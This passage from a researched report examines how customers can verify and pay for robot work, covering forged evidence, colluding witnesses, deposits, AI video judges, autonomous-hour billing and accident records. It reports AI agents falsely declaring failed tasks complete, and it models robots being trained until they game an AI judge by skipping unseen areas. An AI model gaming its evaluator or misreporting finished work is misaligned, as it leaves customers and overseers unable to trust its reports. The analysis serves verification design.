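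(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.9603) ≈ 0.12%.

If the robot can also write the bin's message, every false record that looks right comes with a false confirmation. The 0.01 in the formula becomes 0.5, and the result rises to about 5.5%, or 55 false claims in 1,000 paid jobs instead of one.

| Evidence the customer requires | False claims among those paid |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Robot's record only | 5.3% |
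| Both, when the robot can forge both | 5.5% |
| Bin's confirmation only | 0.23% |
| Both, when they err independently | 0.12% |

A bin whose message the robot can forge is slightly worse than no bin, because it stops no cheating and honest owners lose a fee whenever it misses a real pickup. An independent bin provides most of the protection against cheating by itself, but the customer still needs the robot's record to know which robot to pay.

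Even if the robot can forge the bin's message in only one in ten cases where its own false record passes, the share of false claims among paid ones rises from 0.12% to about 0.7%. A customer with 1,000 tokens to spend on a better bin should therefore probably protect its key before improving its sensors.

Separate keys don't guarantee independent errors, however. If the owner has the robot drop a piece of wood into the bin, the robot's record and the bin's confirmation will both look right, for the same reason. The calculation would then give far too much weight to their agreement. A camera inside the bin would help.

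### Sending other robots to look

A bin can report only what happens at the bin, so a customer who wants to know whether the floor is clear could ask other robots to check.

In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed a system in which robots from different owners answer such questions together. They tested it with 12 small robots in an arena with a red, a green and a blue landmark. The robots had to agree on the colour of the "valuable" landmark. A tag on each landmark showed whether it was valuable, but a robot had to come within about 10 centimetres to read it.

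Each robot backs its report with a deposit of reputation tokens. The system groups similar reports into a proposed answer and waits until the deposits behind that group exceed two-thirds of the total that all the robots could deposit on it. The robots then vote to accept or reject the proposal by majority, with each vote weighted by its deposit. Robots on the losing side forfeit their deposits to the majority. The majority also receives newly created tokens, so a robot that never reports gradually loses influence.

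The two-thirds threshold is a compromise between two risks from attackers who hold slightly less than a third of the tokens. A higher threshold would let them block every decision by staying silent. With a threshold of one half, their tokens could make up most of the deposits needed for a decision, and they could force through a false answer.

The system can tolerate at most four colluding robots out of 12. In 40 trials with four real attackers, the robots never agreed on a wrong answer. In 400 longer simulated runs, also with four attackers, the attackers won five times, finishing with more than 60% of the tokens. At this limit, an honest mistake by one more robot can change the result. In the other 395 runs, the attackers lost tokens over time, and the average time to reach agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7.

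Some attackers parked in front of the red landmark and formed a wall that kept the other robots away. This slowed the decision about as much as the most disruptive false reporting, but the attackers lost their reputation more slowly. Pacheco and colleagues regard physical interference as an open problem. In the bottle job, an owner could park a robot in the doorway until the customer's witnesses gave up.

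A witness can also wait for the others to report and then copy them, earning the reward for agreeing with the majority without looking at anything. The researchers suggest encrypting the votes until enough deposits have arrived, which would stop robots from copying public answers but wouldn't stop owners from sharing their answers privately.

### Witnesses who vouch for each other

Counting witnesses only helps if they aren't working together. *Practical Location Validation in Participatory Sensing Through Mobile WiFi Hotspots*, a 2018 paper on checking the positions that phone users report, defines a collusion attack in which several users claim a false location and confirm one another's claims. Two robot owners could do the same by claiming bottle pickups that never took place and having their robots confirm each other's claims. An owner with several robots registered under different names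 could do this alone.

The customer can make this harder by choosing the witnesses at random after the owner submits the claim. If a fifth of a large pool of witnesses is colluding with the owner, and honest witnesses always report correctly, a panel chosen by lot will have a dishonest majority in

- 10.4% of cases with three witnesses,
- 5.8% with five,
- 1.2% with eleven.

This improvement is slow for the number of robots it requires. Routinely sending eleven robots to check on one bottle is impractical, although a customer might do so for a random sample of jobs. The calculation also fails if the owner can influence which robots are nearby. In an otherwise empty building, the only available witnesses may all belong to the owner.

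A customer can sometimes catch colluders by asking about a scene whose state the customer already knows. For example, the customer could leave a bottle in a corner, wait for a false claim that the floor is clear, and see which witnesses confirm it.

### What a blockchain adds

Neither RODEO nor Swarm Oracle needs a blockchain to detect a false claim. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) explains that a blockchain admits "only formally correct information by authorized parties", and that anyone who later changes an entry must do so openly and under fixed rules. "Formally correct" means, for example, that the sender's signature is valid and that the sender owns the tokens being spent. The entry "bottle in bin" can therefore satisfy every formal rule while the bottle is still on the floor.

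A blockchain establishes the order of entries. If two robots claim the same bottle, everyone can see which claim the network recorded first, though the earlier claim could still be the false one.

A shared record is also hard to change after a dispute has begun. In *Robotchain*, Fernandes and Alexandre (2019) proposed such a record of robot actions for factories. If a factory and a robot's manufacturer blamed each other for an accident, neither could quietly edit the record.

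But recording every movement on the blockchain would be slow. In Fernandes and Alexandre's tests with five nodes on one computer, an average transaction took about a second, and they concluded that factories would need at least a hundredfold improvement. RODEO avoids the problem by storing the recording off the blockchain and submitting only the task number and the file's location. The entry should also include the file's hash, because otherwise whoever controls the storage could replace the recording later without changing anything on the blockchain.

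Even the permanence of a blockchain record depends on people. In 2016, a hacker exploited a faulty smart contract on Ethereum, the blockchain whose test network RODEO used, and took a large sum. Ballandies and colleagues report that most of the community agreed to undo the theft, while a minority kept the original history, now called Ethereum Classic.

Automatic payment is probably the most useful feature for robot work. The organisation can't withhold the fee once the oracle has approved the job, and the robot's owner can see beforehand that the money is there. But the contract also pays immediately when the oracle is wrong. In RODEO, a single oracle ran on a local server, so anyone with control of that server could also control the payments.

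### Networks that already pay for physical work

The same difficulty affects decentralised physical infrastructure networks (DePIN), in which people install their own equipment, such as wireless hotspots, and earn tokens for the service it provides. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a network can fail even if its blockchain works perfectly, for example if one device poses as several or its owner falsifies the evidence of service. The survey calls the authenticity of physical actions the "last mile" trust problem.

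Helium, one of the best-known of these networks, pays people for providing wireless coverage. Its original method relied partly on reports from witnesses that could observe a hotspot's signal. Jiang and colleagues report that Helium has since moved to a more efficient method that depends on trusted oracles, which gives up some decentralisation. That trade seems sensible, because if the network has to trust somebody to judge the evidence, it is better for everyone to know who that is.

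The survey also describes a safeguard against hasty automatic payment. The network records a signed receipt at once but treats the reward as provisional while witnesses or oracles check the evidence and others can challenge the claim. For a bottle pickup, a one-day delay would give the customer time to hear from somebody who had walked through the hall.

Measured rates of fraud in live networks are hard to find, but in *Trust or Bust*, Shastri, Atrey and colleagues (2025) measured how much a hotspot's owner could gain by cheating in an experimental network. The network charged customers for the time they were connected, so an owner could earn more by slowing their downloads. Throttling a connection that normally ran at 100 megabits per second raised earnings by up to 378%. Splitting the slowdown into several short bursts earned as much extra as one long burst and was less likely to attract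 attention.

That experiment shows how much a cheat could gain, not how many people cheat. It also shows that the payment rule can create the motive. Paying for a cleaning robot by the minute creates the same incentive for slow work, and the robot's record of that work could still be completely accurate.

### How large a deposit must be

A deposit discourages cheating by giving the robot's owner something to lose besides the fee. The owner pays it before the job and forfeits it if the customer detects a false claim. RODEO's escrow, by contrast, holds the customer's money to protect the owner.

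Let R be the payment, S the deposit, c_work the cost of doing the job and c_forge the cost of faking the evidence. The customer detects a false claim with probability p. For now, assume that honest claims always pass.

An honest owner earns R − c_work. A cheat earns an average of (1 − p)R − pS − c_forge. Honesty pays at least as well when

p(R + S) ≥ c_work − c_forge.

For example, a job might pay 100 tokens and cost 60 to do, while faking the evidence costs 5. The customer catches one false claim in five, perhaps by visiting a random fifth of the jobs. Without a deposit, a cheat earns an average of 75 tokens and an honest owner only 40. With a deposit of S tokens, honesty earns at least as much as cheating when 0.2 × (100 + S) ≥ 55, so the deposit must be at least 175, the amount at which both earn an average of 40.

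| Chance of detecting a false claim | Smallest sufficient deposit |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 450 |
| 20% | 175 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 55% or more | 0 |

Deposits are therefore a poor substitute for good evidence. At a detection rate of 5%, an owner with 20 robots at work would have to tie up 20,000 tokens to earn 2,000. Above 55%, the risk of losing the fee is enough to deter false claims. The independent bin from the earlier example would expose enough of them to make a deposit unnecessary.

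A cautious customer should ask for a deposit of slightly more than 175. Developing a forgery may be expensive the first time, but the owner can often reuse it, so the cost per job approaches zero and the required deposit rises to 200. No deposit based on the fee will deter an owner who has a larger reason to lie, such as hiding the cause of an accident.

If an owner and a dishonest witness collude, they can share their gains and losses, so S becomes the sum of their two deposits. But the witness may have been the customer's main way of detecting fraud. If bribing the witness reduces the detection rate from 20% to 5%, the two deposits together must be at least 1,000.

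### When the honest robot loses its deposit

Real checks sometimes reject honest work. If this happens with probability α, and the owner loses both the fee and the deposit each time, the condition becomes

(p − α)(R + S) ≥ c_work − c_forge.

With p at 20% and α at 4%, roughly the rate at which the two sources in the bin example fail to confirm a real pickup, the deposit has to rise from 175 tokens to about 244, and the honest owner's average profit falls from 40 tokens to 26. At an α of 10%, the necessary deposit is 450 tokens and an honest owner loses an average of 15 tokens per job, so the deposit would drive away honest owners as well as every cheat. If a customer's checks are unreliable, the owner should get the deposit back after a doubtful result and lose it only when there is positive evidence of fraud.

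Customers can also make false accusations on purpose. Shastri and colleagues describe how users of a wireless network could deliberately lose data and then claim a refund for failed service. In the bottle job, the customer owns the bin and could switch off its transmitter. A signature prevents the robot's owner from inventing a confirmation, but it can't force the bin to send one. If the customer also received the forfeited deposit, they would gain 275 tokens by denying a real pickup, the 100-token refund plus the 175-token deposit.

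Swarm Oracle gives the losers' deposits to the majority. This works well as long as honest robots hold most of the tokens, but it would have rewarded the attackers for lying in the five runs they won. Giving forfeited deposits to neither side would be safer. The customer could also be required to put down a deposit before accusing anyone, and lose it if a third party finds the accusation false.

### Paying in small steps

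The parties can sometimes avoid large deposits by dividing the job. This would have suited RODEO's battery charges. The organisation sold the electricity and supplied the energy log used as evidence, so the robot was in the position of the distrustful customer.

*RoboComm* (Singh and Pandey, 2025) proposes a way for two robots to trade energy one unit at a time. The seller transfers a unit and signs a message with the total so far. The buyer checks that the energy has arrived and signs over the agreed number of credit points. The robots exchange these messages directly and use the blockchain only to open the trade and record the final result. If one robot stops cooperating, the other can submit the latest signed state, so neither has much more than one unit at risk.

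This works because a battery lets the buyer measure each unit on arrival. An absent customer can't count bottles as they arrive, but a bin that signs its own messages could. The customer could then pay for twenty bottles in twenty small payments. Cleaning a room is harder to divide into payments, because a robot could collect most of the fee for the open floor and never return for the dirty corner behind the sofa.

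## From recorded movement to a finished task

Suppose a hotel hires a cleaning robot, and every reading in the robot's record is true. The robot covered the open floor, its brush motor drew the right current, and its camera filmed the real room. The hotel still can't conclude that the room is clean. The record doesn't cover the floor behind the sofa, and nobody has said whether "clean" includes it.

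A task is finished when a certain condition is met, and somebody has to define that condition. A robot that cleans the floor but leaves the bed unmade has finished if the hotel's definition is "no visible dirt on the floor", but not if it is "ready for the next guest". The definition also has to include a time, because a floor that was clean at 14:06 may be dirty by 14:10.

Sensors can check only part of the condition. A camera can show crumbs on a carpet but not bacteria on a door handle, and it can miss even visible faults if they are small. In a simulated task that Bai and colleagues used, a T-shirt folded 2 centimetres out of line was off by only about eight pixels in the image from the robot's head camera.

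### Conditions before and after

Programmers often define what a piece of code should do by a precondition, which must be true before it runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. The same method works for the bottle job:

- Precondition: the marked bottle is on the floor of the hall.
- Postcondition: the same bottle is in the bin.
- Throughout: the robot keeps to the speed limit near people.

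The postcondition should describe a state, not a movement, because "the gripper opened above the bin" is true even if the bottle bounces off the rim.

*Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) applies this rule to robots that carry out several tasks in a row. An AI model uses an image from the robot's head camera to decide whether the required state holds, but only when the gripper and arm readings suggest that the robot has just grasped or released something. A wrong "yes" makes the robot stop too early, and the tasks that follow may fail as well.

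Checking each action isn't enough, however, because a robot can set down every domino without dropping one and still leave gaps too wide for the row to fall. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after each grasp and placement. The checks agreed with human labels in 88.6% of 149 cases (97.3% for grasps, 80.0% for placements). When the AI agent received reports of failed actions, it declared 81.2% of its failed attempts complete, down from 87.5%. Automatic retries lowered the figure to 75.0%, but neither the reports nor the retries raised the success rate.

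### Which claims are easier to prove

Some conditions are much easier to check than others. The table runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Claim | Example | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The robot was within 3 metres of the bin | A timed radio reply from a sealed chip | The chip may not be in the robot |
| Measured quantity | The battery received 2 kilowatt-hours | A meter on each side | Somebody has to calibrate the meters |
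| Change in an object | The bottle moved from the floor to the bin | Independent observations before and after | They may not show who moved it |
| Quality of work | The room is clean | An agreed standard and random inspections | Inspectors may disagree or miss a spot |
| Omission | The robot never entered the bedroom | A continuous record, or a seal on the door | Every gap in the record matters |
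| How the work was done | No person steered the robot | Control over every way to influence the robot | Somebody may have overlooked one |

The order can change with the details. AliDrone could prove that a drone didn't go somewhere because a drone can travel only so far in the time between two known positions. A similar limit can't prove that a robot never photographed a guest, because taking a photo takes only a fraction of a second.

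Completing a task and doing it well need separate checks. *VISOR* (2026), a study of AI models that assess robot videos, has the models judge separately whether the robot succeeded and how well it did the task. A robot that knocks a glass against two others before putting it on the right shelf has succeeded, but it did the task poorly enough that the hotel may not want to use it again.

### Proving that nobody steered the robot

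Teleoperation means that a person controls a robot from a distance. A customer may want to rule it out because a remote operator could look around their home, or because they are paying for a robot that works by itself. An operator can easily prove that they took part, for example by signing a message during the job, but to prove that nobody did, the owner has to exclude every way a person could have helped.

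Proofs of execution could show that the autonomous control program calculated the motor commands and took its images directly from the camera. But many robots accept instructions in ordinary language, so a person could still guide the robot by sending "a little to the left" and "now close the gripper". The customer would therefore need a signed record of every instruction. A second computer could also drive the motors while the attested one ran without controlling them, unless the motor controllers accepted only commands signed by the attested computer. These measures would not reveal a helper in the room who hands the robot a towel.

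A hotel that controls its own building could test for a remote operator by cutting the robot's network connection at random moments. A robot that depended on an operator would stop or start making mistakes. An autonomous robot whose AI model runs in a data centre would do the same, so the test works only if the model is on board. The test would also miss an operator with a separate radio link. For most jobs, the customer will probably have to settle for evidence that the usual remote-control channel was closed.

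### Comparing the job with a simulation

A simulated twin is a computer model of the robot and its surroundings that follows the real job. Alt, Picklum and colleagues describe one for laboratory robots in *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025), using sterility testing as an example. Their system simulates the expected outcome before the robot acts, then copies the robot's movements in the twin as they happen. Afterwards, it compares the real observations with the predicted ones, pixel by pixel and by meaning. If they differ, it generates an explanation.

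A component called RobAuditor uses the recorded trace to check whether the robot completed a task:

1. It turns the trace into a structured account of what the robot did, observed and inferred.
2. When somebody asks about a task, it selects checking programs that suit that task.
3. These programs run and can request further facts, such as an object's diameter.
4. RobAuditor combines their results into a yes or no, a level of confidence, an explanation and, where needed, a recovery plan.

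Comparing a digital twin's prediction with a camera image goes further than RODEO's oracle, which mainly checked that the robot had moved correctly. If the twin predicts a bottle in the bin but the camera shows an empty bin, the mismatch is evidence that the job failed.

The twin can check only what its builders modelled. If they modelled the floor as a plain flat surface, the twin can predict where the robot will drive but not whether any dirt will remain. The trace and the twin can also contain the same mistake. If the robot's software labels a full bottle as empty and the twin starts from that label, the prediction and the record may agree despite the error.

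### AI models as judges

The hotel could instead give the video to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, and ask whether the robot finished. A separate judge can help even without new evidence. Bai and colleagues showed one the final images that the agents had already received before wrongly declaring success. It recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model in a fresh context. The judge often helped simply by checking, because the agents had made most of these claims without taking another look.

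The usual measure for such judges is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures they recognise. Guessing scores 0.50.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge whether an attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, misjudging roughly one attempt in four, though it dates from 2025 and newer models may do better. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where parts had to fit closely together. On video, a peg that stops just short of the bottom of its hole looks much like one that is fully in.

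Two obvious remedies helped only slightly. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best model alone. Cropping the video to the relevant part raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797.

A judge trained on robot videos can score well on a familiar robot but have no advantage over its original model on unfamiliar ones. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that one such judge reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts by a familiar model of robot. On 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 89.0% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the original model without that training.

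*OSCAR* (2026), a project that generates videos of robot actions, tested its judge on 100 real clips, and its verdicts matched people's on 78. The judge approved only 10% of the failures but also rejected about a third of the successes.

| Judge | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in a 2025 test cited by Navasardyan and colleagues | One robot dataset | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o, in *FailBench* | 13 datasets | 0.69 |
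| Gemini 3 Flash, in *FailBench* | The same 13 | 0.77 |
| *RoboJev* | A familiar robot | 0.95 |
| *OSCAR*'s judge | 100 real clips | 0.78 |

The two results for GPT-4o show how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on the test. A hotel should test a judge on its own rooms, with the camera positions it will use.

### When the evidence is missing or contradictory

A judge that must answer yes or no will sometimes have to guess. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one of the best models and found that it leaned towards "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. Letting the judge withhold a verdict would be better.

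Saruwatari (2026), in *The Verification Gap in Networked Physical AI*, proposes a framework with that option. It deals with decisions before a robot acts, such as whether to enter an aisle that another robot reports as clear, but its distinctions also suit payment afterwards. The parties first agree on an "evidence contract", which lists the records they require and the rules for valid ones. The system then checks in this order:

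1. It ignores any record that is too old, too uncertain, from an untrusted source or about a different action.
2. If a remaining record contradicts a required claim, the result is Reject.
3. If nothing contradicts the claims and all the required records are there, the result is Accept.
4. Otherwise, the result is Abstain.

Suppose the hotel requires one photograph of the bedroom and one of the bathroom, both taken after the robot finished. If the bathroom photograph is missing, there is an evidence gap, and the hotel should ask for another before refusing the fee. If a valid photograph shows a wet towel on the floor, the evidence conflicts with the claim, and the hotel can reject the claim without waiting for the other photograph. If both photographs are fine but the head housekeeper, who alone may approve payment, hasn't received them, there is an authority gap, which more photographs wouldn't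 fix.

Evidence that a robot didn't finish a task has to pass the same checks as evidence that it did. Otherwise a hotel could avoid paying by producing last week's picture of a dirty floor.

Saruwatari tested the logic in a small synthetic model with two devices and two pieces of evidence, and it passed all 11 checks. The test involved no real robots. Accept means only that the records satisfy the contract, so dirt on the floor behind the sofa can't change the result if the contract doesn't mention that area.

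### A judge's mistakes in 1,000 jobs

Suppose a hotel sends robots to clean 1,000 rooms and they leave 50 unfinished. A judge approves 98% of the finished rooms and 10% of the unfinished ones.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Unfinished | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

The hotel pays for five unfinished rooms, about 0.5% of those approved, which seems acceptable. But 19 of the 64 refusals, or 30%, are wrong, so a refusal should lead to a second check before anybody loses a deposit. A judge with the same error rates as the one in *OSCAR* would also approve five unfinished rooms, but would refuse payment for 323 finished ones.

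### Training robots to satisfy the judge

These figures hold only as long as the robots keep failing in the same ways. The 10% is an average over different kinds of failure. Suppose the judge catches all 45 unfinished rooms that have dirt in plain view, but approves the other five, where the dirt is behind the sofa and out of the camera's view.

The robots' owner then notices that nobody refuses to pay because of dirt behind the sofa. The owner has the robots skip that area in 300 more rooms to save time.

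| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finished rooms | 950 | 650 |
| Rooms with visible dirt | 45 | 45 |
| Rooms with dirt behind the sofa | 5 | 305 |
| Approved rooms | 936 | 942 |
| Unfinished rooms among those approved | 0.5% | 32% |

The judge is the same, but it now approves 87% of unfinished rooms instead of 10%. The hotel would see only a slightly higher approval rate, which looks like an improvement.

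Training can have the same effect without anybody intending it. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, developers already use such verdicts as rewards for robots and to select training data, typically as if the verdicts were the truth. Suppose a developer keeps only the approved attempts and trains the next version of the robot to imitate them, then repeats the process. Rooms with visible dirt disappear after the first round. But the judge wrongly refuses 2% of finished rooms and never refuses a room with dirt behind the sofa. After n rounds, the ratio of hidden failures to finished rooms is

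(5/950) × (1/0.98)ⁿ.

After 100 rounds, about 4% of rooms have dirt behind the sofa, and after 300 rounds, 69% do. Real training is less regular than this but can be faster. If the reward favours quick work as well as approval, not cleaning behind the sofa has a further advantage.

The remedy is to have somebody inspect a few approved rooms at random and move the sofa. In the example with 305 hidden failures, an inspector who checked 20 approved rooms would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of finding nothing wrong. The developer should also measure the judge's accuracy again on the newly trained robot, because its accuracy on the old robot's mistakes is a poor guide to its accuracy on the new one's.

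### Charging for robot work by the hour

On 29 October 2026, the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT introduced a unit of robot labour called the Worken, which AGIBOT (2026) describes as a proposed framework for measuring productive work. Koetsier (2026), in *World’s Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change*, explains the name as a blend of "work" and "token", the unit in which companies measure AI output. The formula is

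Worken = active robots × autonomous hours × efficiency ratio,

where the efficiency ratio compares the robot's output with a human benchmark. Ziniu News's *演完“绝活”开始“算工时”* (2026) gives the example of a robot that directs visitors at a Beijing hospital. In October, it ran autonomously for 170 hours, which AGIBOT counted as 153 Worken. That implies an efficiency ratio of 0.9.

The number of active robots is the easiest factor to attest. Each robot's trusted chip can sign a fresh nonce, and signed positions and motor readings can show that the robot isn't standing in a warehouse. A customer on site can also count the robots.

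Signed timestamps can show how long a robot ran, but not that it ran without help. O’Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, warns that the time a robot is switched on often includes operator interventions, resets and pauses to cool down. Sources also differ on what "autonomous" means. Hu (2026), in *给机器人算“绩效”*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai, says the robot must not depend on humans, whereas Ziniu News describes autonomy as working with little human intervention.

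That difference matters because people still work alongside these robots. Hu reports that AGIBOT's deployments began with one employee per robot and later had one for every three. The company wants one for every ten by the end of 2026. These employees might do no more than charge batteries and make repairs, but a contract should specify which kinds of help stop the timing of the robot's work.

The efficiency ratio is the hardest factor because it depends on the choice of a human benchmark, which sensor data can't determine. If a robot cleans four rooms an hour, its ratio is 0.8 against a person who cleans five and 1 against a person who cleans four. Switching from the first benchmark to the second raises the customer's bill by 25% for the same work. O'Shei expects this comparison to be the contentious part and points out that it depends on narrow definitions of the task. Hu's largest reported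 total is 33,480 Worken, from 300 robots that entertained visitors at the Chimelong resort in Zhuhai. It's hard to say what a person's standard hourly output would be in that job.

Factory work is easier to count. AGIBOT reports 64,828 robot tasks during a six-day livestream from a production line, with a success rate of 99.99%, which would mean about six failures. The factory could compare that claim with its own records of misplaced or damaged parts. The line's total output of 17,625 would be less useful for checking it, because people and other machines also worked on the line.

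AGIBOT currently uses Worken only internally, but Hu reports that a senior executive, Wang Chuang, has suggested selling packages of robot work and charging by Worken. The billing company would then have a reason to inflate every factor. Because the formula multiplies them, overstating each by 10% would raise the bill by 33%. A hospital could protect itself by fixing the benchmark in advance, for example as the number of visitors a human receptionist directs correctly in an hour. It could then ask a random sample of visitors whether they reached the right department.

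## Using the evidence to assign responsibility

At 14:06, a cleaning robot reports that a hotel corridor is dry. At 14:10, a guest slips there and breaks a wrist. The hotel, the robot's owner and the manufacturer could each face a claim for compensation, and each would have an incentive to blame the others.

An investigator has to find out what happened, what caused it and who is responsible. Attestation helps a lot with establishing what happened and a little with establishing the cause. It helps establish responsibility only through rules for assigning it.

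What happened, including whether the floor was wet and what the robot reported, is a question of fact. Attestation can tie the report to a machine, a program and a time, but a false sensor reading or a staged scene can still make the evidence unreliable.

The cause is harder to establish because the robot's report contributed to the fall only if the guest would have been safe without it, and no recording of the afternoon can show that directly. But if the record preserves the exact program and its inputs, an investigator can change one input, run the program again and see whether it still reports a dry floor.

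Contracts and laws determine who is responsible for the accident. The cleaning contract might make the robot's owner pay for every fall, while a product liability law might make the manufacturer pay for a defect even if nobody was careless. The same signed record can therefore lead to different results in two countries.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log may meet a duty to record events without showing that effective human oversight was possible. For example, an entry recording that a hotel employee was on duty from 14:00 to 15:00 doesn't show whether the employee saw the robot's report or could have kept the corridor closed.

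### Black boxes for robots

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), the device records all relevant data, including the internal state of the robot's ethical governor, the software that checks planned actions against ethical rules. Investigators could then follow the robot's reasoning just before an accident.

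*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) compares the device with existing recorders. A flight recorder typically keeps the latest 17 to 25 hours of data. A car's event data recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds, which can be enough for a crash because the harm is immediate. In the hotel, four minutes passed between the report and the fall, and the guest might not complain until the next day. The recording period therefore has to cover the time it takes people to notice the harm.

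Investigators also have to be able to read the data without the manufacturer's help. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for this kind of recorder and invites comments. The recorder in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) converts messages from different robots into a common format. In one project, it copied its data to a central server only after the robot finished a mission and returned to its charging station. If a robot crashed on the way back, the only copy of that mission's data would still be on board.

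*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) gives a good reason to record a robot's decisions as well as its movements. If a warehouse robot stops without warning and a worker walks into it, a record of its speed doesn't explain why it stopped. Temel's framework stores what the robot detected, which alternatives it considered, why it chose one, and what would have changed the choice. In one simulated case, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away, and the record showed that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away.

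Temel reports that 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions contained everything needed to reconstruct them, but also reports that 23 did not, which would make the figure 95.4%. Temel chose the simulation's failure rates, so neither number predicts much about a real warehouse.

An audit can find problems before an accident makes the recorder's data necessary. In *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) present a framework for applying the European Union's AI Act to a robotic system and validate it on a real use case. They point out that AI auditing still lacks established standards and accredited certifications, particularly for robots that learn by trial and error. An auditor of the cleaning robot could discover, for example, that it never records whether the floor is wet.

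### Evidence of who authorised an action

The guest's claim may depend on whether somebody told the robot to skip drying the floor. Sokolov describes a signed record for such questions, called an action evidence package. It lists the action, the person or policy that authorised it, the inputs and the outcome. The AI agent's own software writes the whole record, so a well-formed record could come from a different AI model than the one the owner claims to use.

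Sokolov therefore joins the record to a hardware attestation and gives separate verdicts on the action and the machine. The action is Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate. The machine is Attested if its measurements match the expected ones, Contested if they don't, and Expired if the evidence is out of date.

The combination helps an investigator decide where to look next. If the action was Unauthorised on an Attested machine, the investigator should ask who gave the instruction and why the robot accepted it. If the action was Authorised on a Contested machine, the hotel's permission was valid but the robot wasn't running the approved software, so the investigator should look at who could have changed the software.

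Sokolov's trial on an emulated chip covered only three of the nine possible combinations, all with a made-up record of an authorised action. To use the method, a robot would need a real chip that measures the model's weights.

### Blame among several agents

Robots often receive commands from other software. In the hotel, a scheduling program might reopen the corridor as soon as the robot reports it dry. A safety program should keep the corridor closed until a moisture sensor confirms that it is dry, but in this case the safety program sends no command.

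*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a method for working out the responsibility of each program, robot and human supervisor. Each one signs its messages, and every message cites the earlier messages it relies on and states its intended effect. The scheduling program's order cites the robot's report, so no one can later deny that the program relied on it. A recorder regularly seals the messages with a Merkle tree, which exposes later changes.

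After an accident, AUDITA works like this:

1. Somebody defines the outcome, such as "a guest fell in the corridor". The system collects the signed messages that led to it.
2. It discards messages whose effects never contributed, such as a second order to open the corridor that arrived after the fall.
3. It looks for a smallest set of messages X that would have prevented the outcome if they had been different, while a second set W stays as it was. A required message that nobody sent also counts. The grade is 1 / (|X| + |W|), where |X| and |W| are the numbers of messages in the sets.
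4. It runs the events again with X changed, and reports X as a cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set margin.
5. It checks separately whether each party broke a duty that was registered in advance.

If the registered duties include accurate reports, the hotel gets this result:

| Party | Conduct | Grade | Broke a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's controller | Reported a wet floor as dry | 1 | Yes |
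| Scheduling program | Reopened the corridor after the report, as its rules require | 1 | No |
| Safety program | Never sent the order to keep the corridor closed | 1 | Yes |

Each party gets a grade of 1 because the fall would not have happened if any one of them had acted differently. If two robots had reported the floor dry and either report had been enough to reopen the corridor, changing only one report would not have prevented the fall. X would then contain both reports, and each robot would get a grade of ½.

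AUDITA finds a party culpable only if it broke a duty and the breach made a difference to the outcome, so it clears the scheduling program. But the rule that let a single robot's report reopen the corridor may have been careless, and the calculation can't show that unless somebody has registered a duty to write better rules. Whoever draws up the list of duties therefore strongly influences who can be found culpable.

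The grades also aren't shares of the blame. They add up to 3 in the table, whereas a court that divides damages needs percentages that add up to 100. Du and Chen intend the result to inform legal judgement, not replace it.

In tests on groups of AI agents solving maths word problems, AUDITA reduced the error of AI judges about threefold. It was also tested on a benchmark, built for the study, of incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents. AUDITA recovered the responsibility written into these incidents and blamed nobody when an accident was nobody's fault, whereas the AI judges always blamed someone.

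The guarantees hold only if investigators can rerun the software exactly, all influence between the parties passes through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. The second condition is particularly doubtful for robots. If a cleaner moved the wet-floor sign, no message would show it. Rerunning the software also can't establish whether the guest would have slipped anyway in those shoes.

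### What the law requires

Many of the European rules on records don't apply yet. Article 12 of the AI Act, which *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes, states that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, as *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) notes.

Nobody has to comply with the logging obligation yet, although Du and Chen describe it as "in force". The European Union postponed it in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, and gave delays in standards and national authorities as reasons. The obligation will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Even then, a type of system already on the market can stay on sale without meeting the new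 requirements unless its design changes significantly.

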